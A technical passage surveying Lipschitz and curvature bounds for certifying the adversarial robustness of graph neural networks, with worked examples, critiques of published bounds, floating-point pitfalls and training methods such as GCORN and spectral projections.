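### Using which activations can switch

Within a small region of inputs, many ReLUs never switch, and a local bound can take advantage of this. Suppose a prediction has the margin

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x − 6)

for a single input x. When x is above 2, both units are on and the slope is 4, which is the global constant. (The product bound is slightly larger, about 4.5.) At x = 1 the margin is 1, so the global constant certifies a radius of 0.25. But within distance 1 of that point the second unit stays off, and the slope is at most 1. The local constant certifies a radius of 1, which is exact because the margin reaches zero at x = 0.

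Bounding the range of each unit's input over the region shows which units can switch. Units that are always off can be removed from the network, and those that are always on are linear, so their slopes are known and add no slack. Only the remaining units need a worst-case bound on their slopes.

In the first layer of a GCN, these ranges are easy to compute. If the features change by at most R in Euclidean norm, the input to hidden unit i at node v changes by at most

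‖Â_v‖₂ · ‖w_i‖₂ · R,

where Â_v is row v of Â and w_i is column i of W₁. When all nodes have degree d, the first factor is 1/√d. On a graph where every degree is 100, the ranges are ten times narrower than for an isolated node, so fewer units can switch.

But the ranges differ between nodes, and one must recompute them for every input and region. For a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units per node, the prediction for a Cora paper with 168 neighbours depends on 169 × 16 = 2,704 hidden units. Fewer solvers can handle a LipSDP problem restricted to that neighbourhood than the corresponding problem for an isolated paper. Certifying the whole graph would require solving thousands of such problems.

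Tracking every unit does not always certify more images than a global Lipschitz bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared a global Lipschitz certificate with DeepPoly, a verifier that follows the range of each unit through the network. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, DeepPoly verified 41.3% of the test images as both robust and correctly classified, compared with 36.0% for the Lipschitz certificate. On Fashion MNIST, DeepPoly verified only 49.4%, compared with 79.5% for the Lipschitz certificate, even though DeepPoly had to cover a smaller set of perturbations. Both networks were trained with a method built around global Lipschitz certificates, which probably favours the Lipschitz certificate, although Murray's results suggest that the global bound is still loose on CIFAR-10. DeepPoly took 195 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on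 a graphics processor, while a Lipschitz check took about 6 milliseconds on a laptop.

### A separate bound for each node

Message passing makes it possible to tighten the bound with less computation. A certificate for one node only has to limit the change in that node's scores, and most of the graph has little or no influence on them.

Let Δx_u be the change in node u's features and Δh_v the resulting change in node v's vector after one layer. The layer takes a weighted sum over v's neighbours, multiplies it by W₁ and applies ReLU. By the triangle inequality,

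‖Δh_v‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · Σ_u Â_vu ‖Δx_u‖.

The next layer does the same with the changes ‖Δh_u‖ in place of ‖Δx_u‖, and substituting one inequality into the other multiplies Â by itself. After k layers, the scores of node v change by at most

‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_k‖₂ · Σ_u (Â^k)_vu ‖Δx_u‖.

The entry (Â^k)_vu is a walk sum like those Abbahaddou and colleagues used for other norms, but it includes only walks between u and v. It is zero if u is more than k edges from v.

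On the path a–b–c with two layers, row a of Â² is about (0.42, 0.34, 0.17). A change at c is multiplied by 1/6 when it reaches a, whereas the global bound uses a factor of 1 for every change. If the attacker can spread the change over all three nodes, the factor is the Euclidean length of the row, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This is about 0.56 for node a and 0.65 for node b.

For the two-layer GCN with weight norms 2 and 1.5, the global bound gave a node with margin 1 a certified radius of 0.24. At node a, the radius is now 0.42, or 1.41 if only c's features can change.

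The formula also handles a separate limit for each node, which a single Euclidean budget cannot represent. If each of the three feature vectors may change by at most 0.1, the node-level bound guarantees that the margin at a stays above 0.60. The global bound has to allow for a total change of √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17, so it guarantees only that the margin stays above 0.26.

This takes little more computation than the global bound, because it needs only the weight norms and a few products with a sparse matrix. The possible gain grows with the size of the graph. In a connected graph, the factor for node v never increases as layers are added, and it tends to √(d_v/D), where D is the sum of all degrees. For a node of degree 5 in a graph with as many nodes and edges as Cora, this limit is about 0.02, though with two or three layers the factor will normally be well above it.

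Bounding each node separately loses little on the path, even when the goal is a bound for the whole output. Luo and colleagues prove that the squared Lipschitz constant of several outputs joined together is at most the sum of their squared constants. For the path, this gives a factor of about 1.03, slightly above the true value of 1. However, when counting how many predictions can change at once, separate bounds allow the attacker to use the full budget against each node in turn, which is a looseness that collective certificates avoid.

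The node-level bound does not account for mismatched weights. For the diagonal matrices introduced earlier, the product of the weight norms is still 4. Replacing this product with the norm of |W₁| · |W₂|, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values, keeps the bound sound and reduces the factor to 0.2. If the weights have mixed signs, this norm can exceed the product of the separate norms, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

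### The largest Jacobian on the data is an estimate

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The largest Jacobian norm over a dataset, like the largest gradient among sampled inputs, is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot be used for certification.

An upper bound can also become only an estimate if part of it is computed by a search that may miss the maximum. Scaman and Virmaux tighten the product bound with SeqLip, which splits the network into pairs of consecutive layers and takes the worst activation pattern for each pair. They can try every pattern for layers with at most about 20 units. For larger layers they use gradient ascent, which may miss the worst pattern and return too small a value. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check, but the result is still not guaranteed to be an upper bound for the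 layers they could not check.

*Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi, 2024) presents a Lipschitz bound for GNNs and a way to compute it from the Jacobian. The goal is individual fairness, meaning that the nodes most similar to a given node in the input should also be the most similar to it in the output. During training, the paper's method, JacoLip, computes the norm of the derivatives of each node's output with respect to that node's own features, and adds the largest norm over all nodes to the loss as a penalty.

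This number is not an upper bound on the GNN's Lipschitz constant, because it describes only the slope at the current data, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere. It also leaves out the derivatives with respect to other nodes' features, which can change a node's output even when its own features stay the same. The proof makes the same omission, because it divides the change in a node's output by the change in that node's own input, which may be zero.

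The three-node path shows the effect. Suppose every node has one feature, both weights are 1, and all values stay positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. The derivatives of the nodes' outputs with respect to their own features are the diagonal entries of Â², which are 5/12, 4/9 and 5/12. JacoLip's value is thus 4/9, or about 0.44, while the true constant is 1 for the whole output and 0.65 for node b alone. Dividing b's margin by 0.44 would overstate its certified radius by nearly half.

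Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi acknowledge that they leave out the derivatives between nodes. They argue that including them would make the bound global and that computing a global bound is NP-hard. But including them doesn't make the bound global. A Lipschitz constant is local if the inputs are restricted to a region, and any node's features may change within that region. The problem is NP-hard because it requires maximising over inputs, while computing all the derivatives at one input only takes more time and memory.

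The work does establish that the penalty is useful in training. On ACM, a citation network, adding it to a GCN raised the fairness score, which measures how well the two similarity rankings agree, from 47.3 to 49.8, while accuracy stayed at about 72.4%. On a co-authorship network, adding it to an existing fairness method raised the score from 55.0 to 68.2 with almost no change in accuracy. These results hold whether or not the penalty is a true bound, but a robustness certificate would require it to be one.

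### Rounding errors can break a sound bound

Even a correctly proved bound can fail in practice. The proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are, so the executed network is not a Lipschitz function.

A loose bound does not always leave enough room for rounding. Murray tested this on three image classifiers, using a certifier that others had formally verified for real arithmetic. On all three, he found pairs of inputs that refuted its certificates under 32-bit execution. The certified radii in these cases were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use, a search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

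An adversary who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant, and in real arithmetic the change has almost no effect on the scores. In floating point, however, subtracting two huge numbers leaves a rounding error that is large compared with the scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

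His repair keeps the real-number constant and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin M and ε is the radius, the new test is

M − K·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The proof needs both because it converts the computed margin to its real value at the original input, applies the Lipschitz bound, and converts back to a computed margin at the perturbed input. In the running example with M = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.3, the margin exceeds Kε by 0.4, so the certificate still holds if E₁ + E₂ is below 0.4. Murray bounds both errors layer by layer and also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

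Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so its estimate can be too small for a certified bound. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with A₀ = W, repeatedly computes A_j = A_{j−1}ᵀA_{j−1}, and after n steps raises the Euclidean norm of the entries of A_n to the power 1/2ⁿ. For the 16 × 16 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, this gives 4 at the start, 2 after one step, 1.41 after two and 1.0003 after twelve. Murray's version also adds a bound on its own rounding errors. It took under 20 seconds for his CIFAR-10 network, where exact arithmetic had taken tens of hours.

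The new test rejected every false certificate he had found. On the ordinary digit classifier, it lowered the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, mainly because the inputs are large relative to the certified radius. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.0%. The test certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

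Murray's experiments cover only dense ReLU networks. With a fixed graph, multiplication by Â is one more linear step, so a similar analysis should work for a GCN, but it would need additional error terms. Storing entries of Â such as 1/√6 introduces rounding error, and the sum over neighbours rounds separately from the multiplication by W.

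## How can a graph neural network be trained to have a small constant?

Ordinary training optimises for correct labels and does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant small. One remedy is to add a bound on the constant to the training loss, and another is to keep the weights within a limit. A smaller constant does not by itself improve certification, because scaling down all the scores shrinks the constant but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

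*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that a penalty on the spectral norm of a GCN's weights is bound to fail, because training will lower the penalty simply by rescaling the weights.

Training can lower the penalty without just rescaling the network. Suppose two networks give a node the same margin of 3, but one has a constant of 3 and the other a constant of 1. Their cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, is the same, because with two classes it is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin. The penalty is smaller for the second network, so training favours it, and its certified radius is three times larger. Scaling down a network's outputs raises the loss, which goes from 0.31 to 0.64 when the margin drops from 1 to 0.1. Once a penalty or a limit has settled the size of the constant, training can reduce the loss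 only by finding larger margins at that size, which raises the ratio of margin to constant.

### Penalising the product bound

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the product bound for the current weights times a number μ. The gradient of ‖W‖₂ is the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are the unit vectors that power iteration finds. The penalty therefore shrinks W only along the direction it stretches most, until it stretches another direction more. For two layers with norms 2 and 1.5, lowering the first norm by 0.1 reduces the bound from 3 to 2.85, and lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it to 2.8.

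Jia and colleagues trained GNNs in this way, using the bounds they had derived for GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. The three architectures need different penalties. When the graph is fixed, the GCN bound contains only the weight norms, so the penalty is the same as for an ordinary network. The GraphSAGE bound multiplies the norm of the neighbour weights by the norm of the averaging matrix, so on a graph with very unequal degrees the penalty constrains those weights more strongly than the node's own. A GAT has no finite global constant, so a penalty can be defined only if the features or the attention scores are restricted.

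Jia and colleagues report better test accuracy under random noise, and consistent gains against attacks when they added the penalty to existing defences. These results measure accuracy under particular perturbations. Certification requires computing a sound bound for the trained network, and the penalty alone does not determine how large that bound will be.

The loss can also account directly for the ratio of the margin M to the Lipschitz constant L. Lipschitz-Margin Training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues designed for image classifiers, adds √2·L·ε to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss, where ε is the radius to be certified. If M is 1 and √2·L is 2, the altered margin for ε = 0.6 is −0.2. Doubling all the scores makes it −0.4 and halving them makes it −0.1, so only a larger ratio of M to L can make it positive. The same loss would work for a GCN on a fixed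 graph.

### Training until the bound is tight

A penalty on a loose bound may count sensitivity that the network doesn't have. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the product bound is very loose mainly in networks that weren't trained to keep it small. It attributes the looseness to dead units, biases, badly scaled units and ill-conditioned matrices, which stretch some directions far more than others.

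A dead unit is one that never switches on. If a network computes y = ReLU(1000x) and then z = ReLU(−1000y), its output is always 0, but the product bound is a million.

Whether units cancel can depend on their biases. Suppose 100 ReLU units all receive the same single input with weight 1, and their outputs are alternately added and subtracted. The product bound is √100 × √100 = 100. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the true constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is 50, because only units of one sign are on for inputs between −1 and 1. The product bound and the LipSDP bound are each the same in both cases because they ignore biases.

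Bad scaling is the easiest fault to fix. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the norms of the weight matrices but not the network's output. The earlier example with W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 2) had a product bound of 4 and a true constant of 0.2. Dividing the first unit's incoming weight by 4.47 and multiplying the second's by 4.47, with the opposite changes to the outgoing weights, makes all four diagonal entries about 0.447. This lowers the product bound to 0.2, the value LipSDP gave.

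On a digit classifier with three weight matrices, Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for good scales. ECLipsE, a faster method related to LipSDP, reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes. Rescaling alone could therefore account for more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. Rescaling also works for a GCN, provided each hidden unit has the same scale at every node, because multiplying by Â does not mix hidden units.

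Kuang and colleagues study how ill-conditioned matrices loosen the product bound in networks without activations. They prove that if several square matrices multiply to the identity, whose constant is 1, the product bound reaches its minimum, also 1, exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. A large network can usually compute the same function with many different weights, so a penalty can steer training towards weights that leave less slack in the bound. The extension to networks with activations is a conjecture supported by experiments.

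To deal with the dead units and the biases, Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU by a pair of functions, cos x and sin x. Their derivatives are −sin x and cos x, and the squares of these always add up to 1. The pair therefore passes on every change at full length, and no unit can die. The network needs no hidden biases because

w sin(x + b) = (w sin b) cos x + (w cos b) sin x,

which turns a shift into a change of weights. Two units that would cancel because of their biases now have weights that cancel, and this lowers the norm. Each unit also has a trainable scale.

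To bring the bound toward a target L*, training minimises the loss plus μ times the bound. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ doubles if the bound is 20 and the target is 10.

Kuang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with ten targets between 10 and 100. They compared it with four architectures whose design guarantees the limit. The new network reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten targets, and one of the four, Convex Potential Layers, did so at the three tightest. Even a plain ReLU network with the same penalty beat all four at the three loosest targets. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

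We can use these losses to estimate how the ratio of margin to constant changes with the limit. The estimate below assumes that all training images have the same margin M and that only one incorrect class contributes significantly to each image's loss, so the loss is about e^(−M).

| Limit on the constant | Training loss | Implied margin | Implied certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 18.6 | 0.13 |
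| 27.8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.3 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 | 0.53 |

Tightening the limit tenfold cuts the margin by about 60%, so the radius grows about fourfold. The margins of test images are probably smaller and vary more, but the direction of the change is consistent with the argument about the loss.

Kuang and colleagues did not test the method on graphs. The bound would also hold for a GCN with a fixed graph, because the new activation acts on each node separately and Â has norm 1. It is unknown whether the method would remain accurate on graphs, because the experiments use only digits, on which almost any classifier does well.

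Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that Lipschitz-based certification of image models has been limited in model size, training efficiency and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They propose an architecture that scales to a billion parameters. Size is a smaller obstacle for GNNs. For example, a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units per node needs only about 23,000 weights for Cora.

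### Near-orthonormal weights

One can rebuild each weight matrix so that its norm cannot exceed 1, instead of penalising a norm. Abbahaddou and colleagues do this in a GCN called the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN). Each time the network runs during training, it replaces each weight matrix with an approximation to the nearest orthonormal matrix. All the singular values of an orthonormal matrix are 1.

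The method first divides W by its spectral norm. It then repeats a correction due to Björck and Bowie, which in its simplest form is

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix. This turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a value of 1 stays where it is. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust the original W through the correction. The cost grows with the cube of the number of hidden units but does not depend on the size of the graph.

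Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would already give a product bound of 1. The correction that makes the matrix orthonormal matters for the margins. If a square matrix has singular values 2, 1 and 0.2, dividing by the norm leaves 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so most signals shrink at every layer. An orthonormal matrix gives the same bound but preserves the length of every signal.

The formula s(3 − s²)/2 never exceeds 1 for s between 0 and √3, so one correction repairs a slight underestimate from power iteration. If every layer of a GCN goes through this process, the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth, and a node with margin 1 has a certified radius of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71.

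The paper's theory doesn't quite match its method. Its bounds for feature attacks contain the largest absolute column sum or row sum of each weight matrix, and making the matrix orthonormal does not minimise these sums. For example, the entries of a 16 × 16 orthonormal matrix can all be 1/4 or −1/4, so every row and column has an absolute sum of 4, compared with 1 for the identity matrix. Two such layers contribute a factor of 16 to the bounds.

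Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN on four citation networks and a co-authorship network, with features rescaled so that an attacker could change them continuously. The table gives accuracy in percent under Gaussian noise at the stronger of two settings, and under projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's gradients to search for a harmful change. Parseval regularisation, an older method, penalises deviations from orthonormal weights.

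| Attack | Dataset | GCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cora | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Noise | CiteSeer | 38.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Noise | PubMed | 60.1 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| Noise | CS | 69.9 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Noise | OGBN-Arxiv | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PGD | PubMed | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| PGD | CS | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
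| PGD | OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

On Cora, under PGD, Parseval regularisation accounts for 14.5 of the 17 points that separate GCORN from the plain GCN. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from near-orthonormal weights, however one obtains them. On OGBN-Arxiv, by far the largest of the graphs, neither method made much difference.

GCORN also did well against changes to the edges, although its weight constraint does not directly address them. It had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons with defences built for such attacks. The exceptions include PubMed under Mettack, a poisoning attack, where GCORN reached 71.8% accuracy and the defence GNNGuard reached 84.8%.

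The only certificates in these experiments came from randomised smoothing on Cora. GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN for every number of added and deleted feature entries. Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so this result shows that the trained network's predictions are stable under random flips, but it doesn't test the Lipschitz bound.

### Why expected robustness is weaker than a certificate

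Abbahaddou and colleagues define the vulnerability of a network as the probability that a perturbation within a budget ε changes the output by more than a threshold σ. They call a network robust if this probability is at most γ. A certificate is stricter, since it guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the output by more than σ.

The difference is large when there are many features. Suppose a margin is linear in the 1,433 features of one Cora paper, and the worst perturbation of size ε would lower it by ten times its value. A random perturbation of the same size typically changes it by only about a quarter of its value (10/√1433). Fewer than one random draw in 10,000 would flip the prediction, although an attacker could flip it with a perturbation of size ε/10. The paper's lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness with the same γ therefore cannot hold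 in general under random sampling.

For the GCN, the paper's upper bound on the probability has the form

γ = Lε/σ,

where L is a Lipschitz bound that includes the walk sums described earlier. If γ is below 1, then Lε is below σ, and no perturbation in the budget can change the output by more than σ. The true probability is zero, and the network has a worst-case guarantee. If γ is 1 or more, the formula says nothing, since every probability is at most 1. The probabilistic bound is thus informative only where the ordinary Lipschitz bound already gives a stronger result.

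The definition does add a way to measure average behaviour. Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate the probability by drawing random perturbations and counting how often the output changes too much. GCORN had the lowest estimates among the networks they compared. Such an estimate suits random measurement errors, but it doesn't show that a network is robust to an attacker who can search for harmful perturbations.

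### Projecting onto a joint constraint

Limiting each layer separately rules out some stable networks. For example, the layers diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) each have a constant of 2, which breaks a limit of 1 per layer, but together they have a constant of 0.2. Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues instead constrain a tight expression for the constant of the whole network in *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint* (2024). Their method covers attacks that change the features but not the graph.

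Their method works with matrices that are smaller than those in earlier approaches by a factor of the square of the number of nodes. A GCN illustrates how such a saving arises. If we write all the node features as one long vector, a layer becomes a single matrix, which for Cora with 16 hidden units per node has about 168 billion entries. As with LipSDP, the eigenvectors of Â split this matrix into one small block per eigenvalue, so finding its norm requires only W, which has 22,928 entries. This is a reduction by a factor of 2,708², or about 7.3 million.

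A tight expression for the constant of several layers together is hard to find in general, but one exists when all the weights are non-negative. Switching a ReLU off then only removes non-negative terms, so the slope is steepest when all units are on, and the constant of a GCN is exactly ‖W₁W₂⋯W_k‖₂. With mixed signs this formula is unsound. For example, if two hidden units receive the same input with weight 1 and have output weights 1 and −1, the product of the weights is 0, but the slope is 1 or −1 wherever only one of the units is on. Requiring non-negative weights also limits the network, because no hidden unit can count one word as evidence against what another word suggests.

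Each training step lowers the loss on a batch of data, then projects the new weights by replacing them with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint. For a single matrix whose spectral norm is limited to 1, the nearest matrix has the same singular vectors, with every singular value above 1 reduced to 1. Singular values of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 become 1, 1 and 0.4. Dividing the matrix by its norm would instead give 1, 0.4 and 0.13, which weakens the signal far more along the second and third singular vectors.

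A joint constraint has no such simple projection. Juvina and colleagues update one block of weights at a time and compute each projection iteratively. Updating one block at a time helps because a limit on the norm of a product is a convex constraint on any one matrix when the others are fixed, so the nearest permitted matrix is unique.

They report that the method was effective for node classification on several datasets. If the trained network satisfies the constraint with a limit c, each node also has a certified radius of at least M/(√2·c), with no further computation.

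### Limiting a filter's response to each eigenvalue

Some GNNs use several powers of the graph matrix in one layer. Such a layer consists of graph filters. A filter with coefficients h₁, …, h_K turns a signal x, with one number per node, into

h₁x + h₂Sx + h₃S²x + … + h_K S^(K−1)x,

where S is a symmetric graph matrix such as A or Â. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, control the constant of such filters through their frequency response, the polynomial

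H(λ) = h₁ + h₂λ + … + h_K λ^(K−1).

If x is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the filter multiplies it by H(λ). The Lipschitz constant of the filter is therefore the largest |H(λ)| over the eigenvalues of S. (Arghal and colleagues state this for every p-norm, but it holds only for the Euclidean one. On the star with 100 leaves, Â without self-loops has no eigenvalue above 1, yet its constant in the maximum norm is 10.)

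On the path a–b–c, the eigenvalues λ of Â are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The filter x − Âx has responses 1 − λ of 0, 1/2 and 7/6, so its constant is about 1.17. Adding the constants of the two terms gives a looser bound of 2.

To keep every response within a limit c, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step and then projects each filter. Let P be the matrix that turns a filter's coefficients h into its responses, with a row (1, λ, λ², …) for each eigenvalue λ. Its singular value decomposition is P = UΣQᵀ, with singular values σ_i. The algorithm computes the coordinates Qᵀh, clips the i-th one to between −c/σ_i and c/σ_i, and converts the result back to coefficients.

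This projection leaves out the matrix U, so the responses can exceed c by a factor of up to √K. For two nodes joined by an edge, the eigenvalues of A are 1 and −1, and a filter with two coefficients can have a response of √2·c.

A layer's constant can also exceed the limit on each of its filters. A layer with 16 input features and 16 output features has 256 filters, and at each eigenvalue their responses form a 16 × 16 matrix. The layer's constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. If all 256 responses equal c, the constant is 16c. A certificate should use these norms, computed after training, instead of the limit on each filter.

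Arghal and colleagues extend the method to graphs that change over time. The eigenvalues are then not known in advance, so they draw m of them at random from a chosen distribution and enforce the limit only there. They prove that if

m ≥ (4/ε) · (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ each filter respects the limit on at least a share 1 − ε of the distribution. Here ε and δ are small numbers that one can choose, and ε is not a perturbation size. With five coefficients and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 16,300 samples. The 1,000 samples in their experiment would guarantee only about 88% of the range for filters of that length.

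This guarantee covers most eigenvalues but may fail for most graphs, since a single eigenvalue outside the covered range is enough to break the limit. If a graph had 100 independent eigenvalues, each with a 1% chance of falling outside, at least one would fall outside 63% of the time. The theorem also doesn't limit how large the response can be at those eigenvalues.

For a single filter, the result can be checked without sampling. A filter with five coefficients has a polynomial response of degree four, and its largest absolute value on an interval lies at an endpoint or at one of at most three points where the slope is zero. Checking these points therefore covers the whole interval. If S is Â, the interval from −1 to 1 contains its eigenvalues for every graph.

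Arghal and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks. In the first, a GNN on a fixed graph located where a spreading signal had started. In the second, it steered a group of moving agents that could communicate only with nearby ones, so the graph changed at every step. They added Gaussian noise or worst-case changes to the inputs and measured performance, but issued no certificates. On the first task, the constrained network lost little performance on clean data and did as well against the worst-case changes as a network trained on such attacks. On the second, it did nearly as well. It also beat a network trained with added noise when the test noise differed from the training noise. In the steering task, the responses stayed within the limit over the whole range, so the sampled limits worked better there than the theorem guarantees.

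The same algorithm can instead limit λH′(λ), where H′ is the slope of the response, which controls the effect of certain changes to the graph itself.

### Constraints in very deep networks

Limiting the constant can also make a deep GNN easier to train, because it keeps gradients from exploding. LipschitzNorm does this in attention networks. With a constant of 4 per layer, 64 layers could magnify a gradient by a factor of about 10³⁸.

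*Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tests this by rescaling the weights so that each layer's constant stays below 4, 1 or 0.25. With limits of 1 and 0.25, test accuracy stayed roughly the same up to 512 layers. It also reports training 64-layer GCNs with residual connections for 1,000 epochs on Cora, CiteSeer and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages. Without a limit, these networks fit even their training data poorly. With a limit of 0.25, they reached 100% training accuracy on all three datasets, faster than with the looser limits.

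The residual connections probably explain why such a tight limit does no harm. In a plain network, 64 layers, each with a constant of 0.25, would shrink every signal by a factor of about 10³⁸. With residual connections, the signal survives however small the weights are.

The same connections make the bound useless for certification at this depth. If the limit of 0.25 applies to what each layer adds to its input, the whole layer can have a constant of 1.25. Over 64 layers the product is about 1.6 million, so a node with margin 1 has a certified radius of 0.0000004.

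## When does a curvature bound certify more than a Lipschitz bound?

A Lipschitz certificate is calculated as if the margin fell at its maximum rate all the way from the input to the decision boundary. The rate at the input is often much lower, and it is easy to compute because it is the length of the margin's gradient there. A curvature bound limits how fast the gradient can change, so a margin that starts falling slowly can speed up only gradually.

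Let f be the margin as a function of the input, m its value at the input to be certified, and g the length of its gradient there. From here on, L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and K is the curvature bound, a number such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs. K is thus a Lipschitz bound for the gradient. If f has second derivatives, K also bounds the spectral norm of the Hessian, the matrix that contains them.

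At distance t from the input, the margin can fall at a rate of at most g + Kt. Adding this up from 0 to r gives a total loss of at most gr + Kr²/2, so the margin stays positive as long as m − gr − Kr²/2 > 0. Solving for the distance at which the left side reaches zero gives the certified radius

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

With more than two classes, one computes this radius for each rival and takes the smallest.

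The running example has m = 1 and L = 2, so its Lipschitz radius is 0.5. Suppose the gradient at the input has length 0.5. With K = 0.4, the second-order radius is 1.31, more than twice the Lipschitz radius. With K = 8, it is 0.44, so the Lipschitz certificate is better. The two radii are equal at K = 6.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general condition for the curvature certificate to be at least as good. With the Lipschitz radius m/L inserted, it becomes

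K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

The curvature bound therefore helps most when the slope at the input is far below the maximum and the margin is small. If the margin in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the two radii would be equal at K = 60 instead of K = 6. With K = 8, the second-order radius would be 0.11 and the Lipschitz radius 0.05. With a margin of 10, the radii are equal at K = 0.6, and K = 8 gives a second-order radius of 1.5, compared with a Lipschitz radius of 5.

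There is no need to choose between the two, since the rate of fall at distance t can exceed neither g + Kt nor L. If the margin is still positive when the first limit reaches the second, the combined radius is

m/L + (L − g)²/(2KL).

For K = 8 this is 0.57, which beats both separate certificates. At the tie, where each gives 0.5, the combination gives 0.59.

A curvature bound can also prove that a prediction is not robust. After a distance t, moving against the gradient lowers the margin at a rate of at least g − Kt, so if g² ≥ 2Km, the margin must reach zero within a distance of (g − √(g² − 2Km))/K. With K = 0.1, the node in the example is safe up to a distance of 1.71, and the decision boundary is at most 2.76 away. With K = 0.4, the condition fails and the formula gives no upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

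Entesari and colleagues used this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 56.19% accuracy. At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), they certified 47.16% of the test images as robust and correctly classified, and proved that at most 49.74% could be. The PGD attack gave a lower upper bound of 48.46%, so the proved bound did not narrow the range, though it did not require a search for adversarial examples.

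### Why ReLU is excluded

The curvature certificate needs a smooth activation. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so its slope can change by 1 between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, and no finite curvature bound K exists. The second derivative is at most 0.096 in absolute value for the sigmoid, 0.77 for tanh, and 0.25 for softplus, log(1 + eˣ).

A closer smooth approximation to ReLU doesn't solve the problem. The function log(1 + e^(βx))/β is within 0.07 of ReLU everywhere for β = 10 and within 0.007 for β = 100. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so raising β from 10 to 100 also makes the activation's contribution to K ten times larger.

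However, the second derivative doesn't have to exist everywhere. Entesari and colleagues give the example of ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. With α = 1, its slope is continuous at zero, but its second derivative jumps there. A method that bounds changes in the gradient covers this function, unlike one that computes Hessians.

### Searching for the nearest decision boundary

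The closed formula uses only the margin and its gradient at one point and assumes the worst everywhere else. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had earlier developed a certificate that uses the network itself. They start from the exact problem, which is to minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² over all points x where f(x) = 0, with x₀ the original input. This is hard because the boundary can have any shape. They therefore replace the constraint by a penalty and compute

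d(η) = minimum over x of [ ½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x) ].

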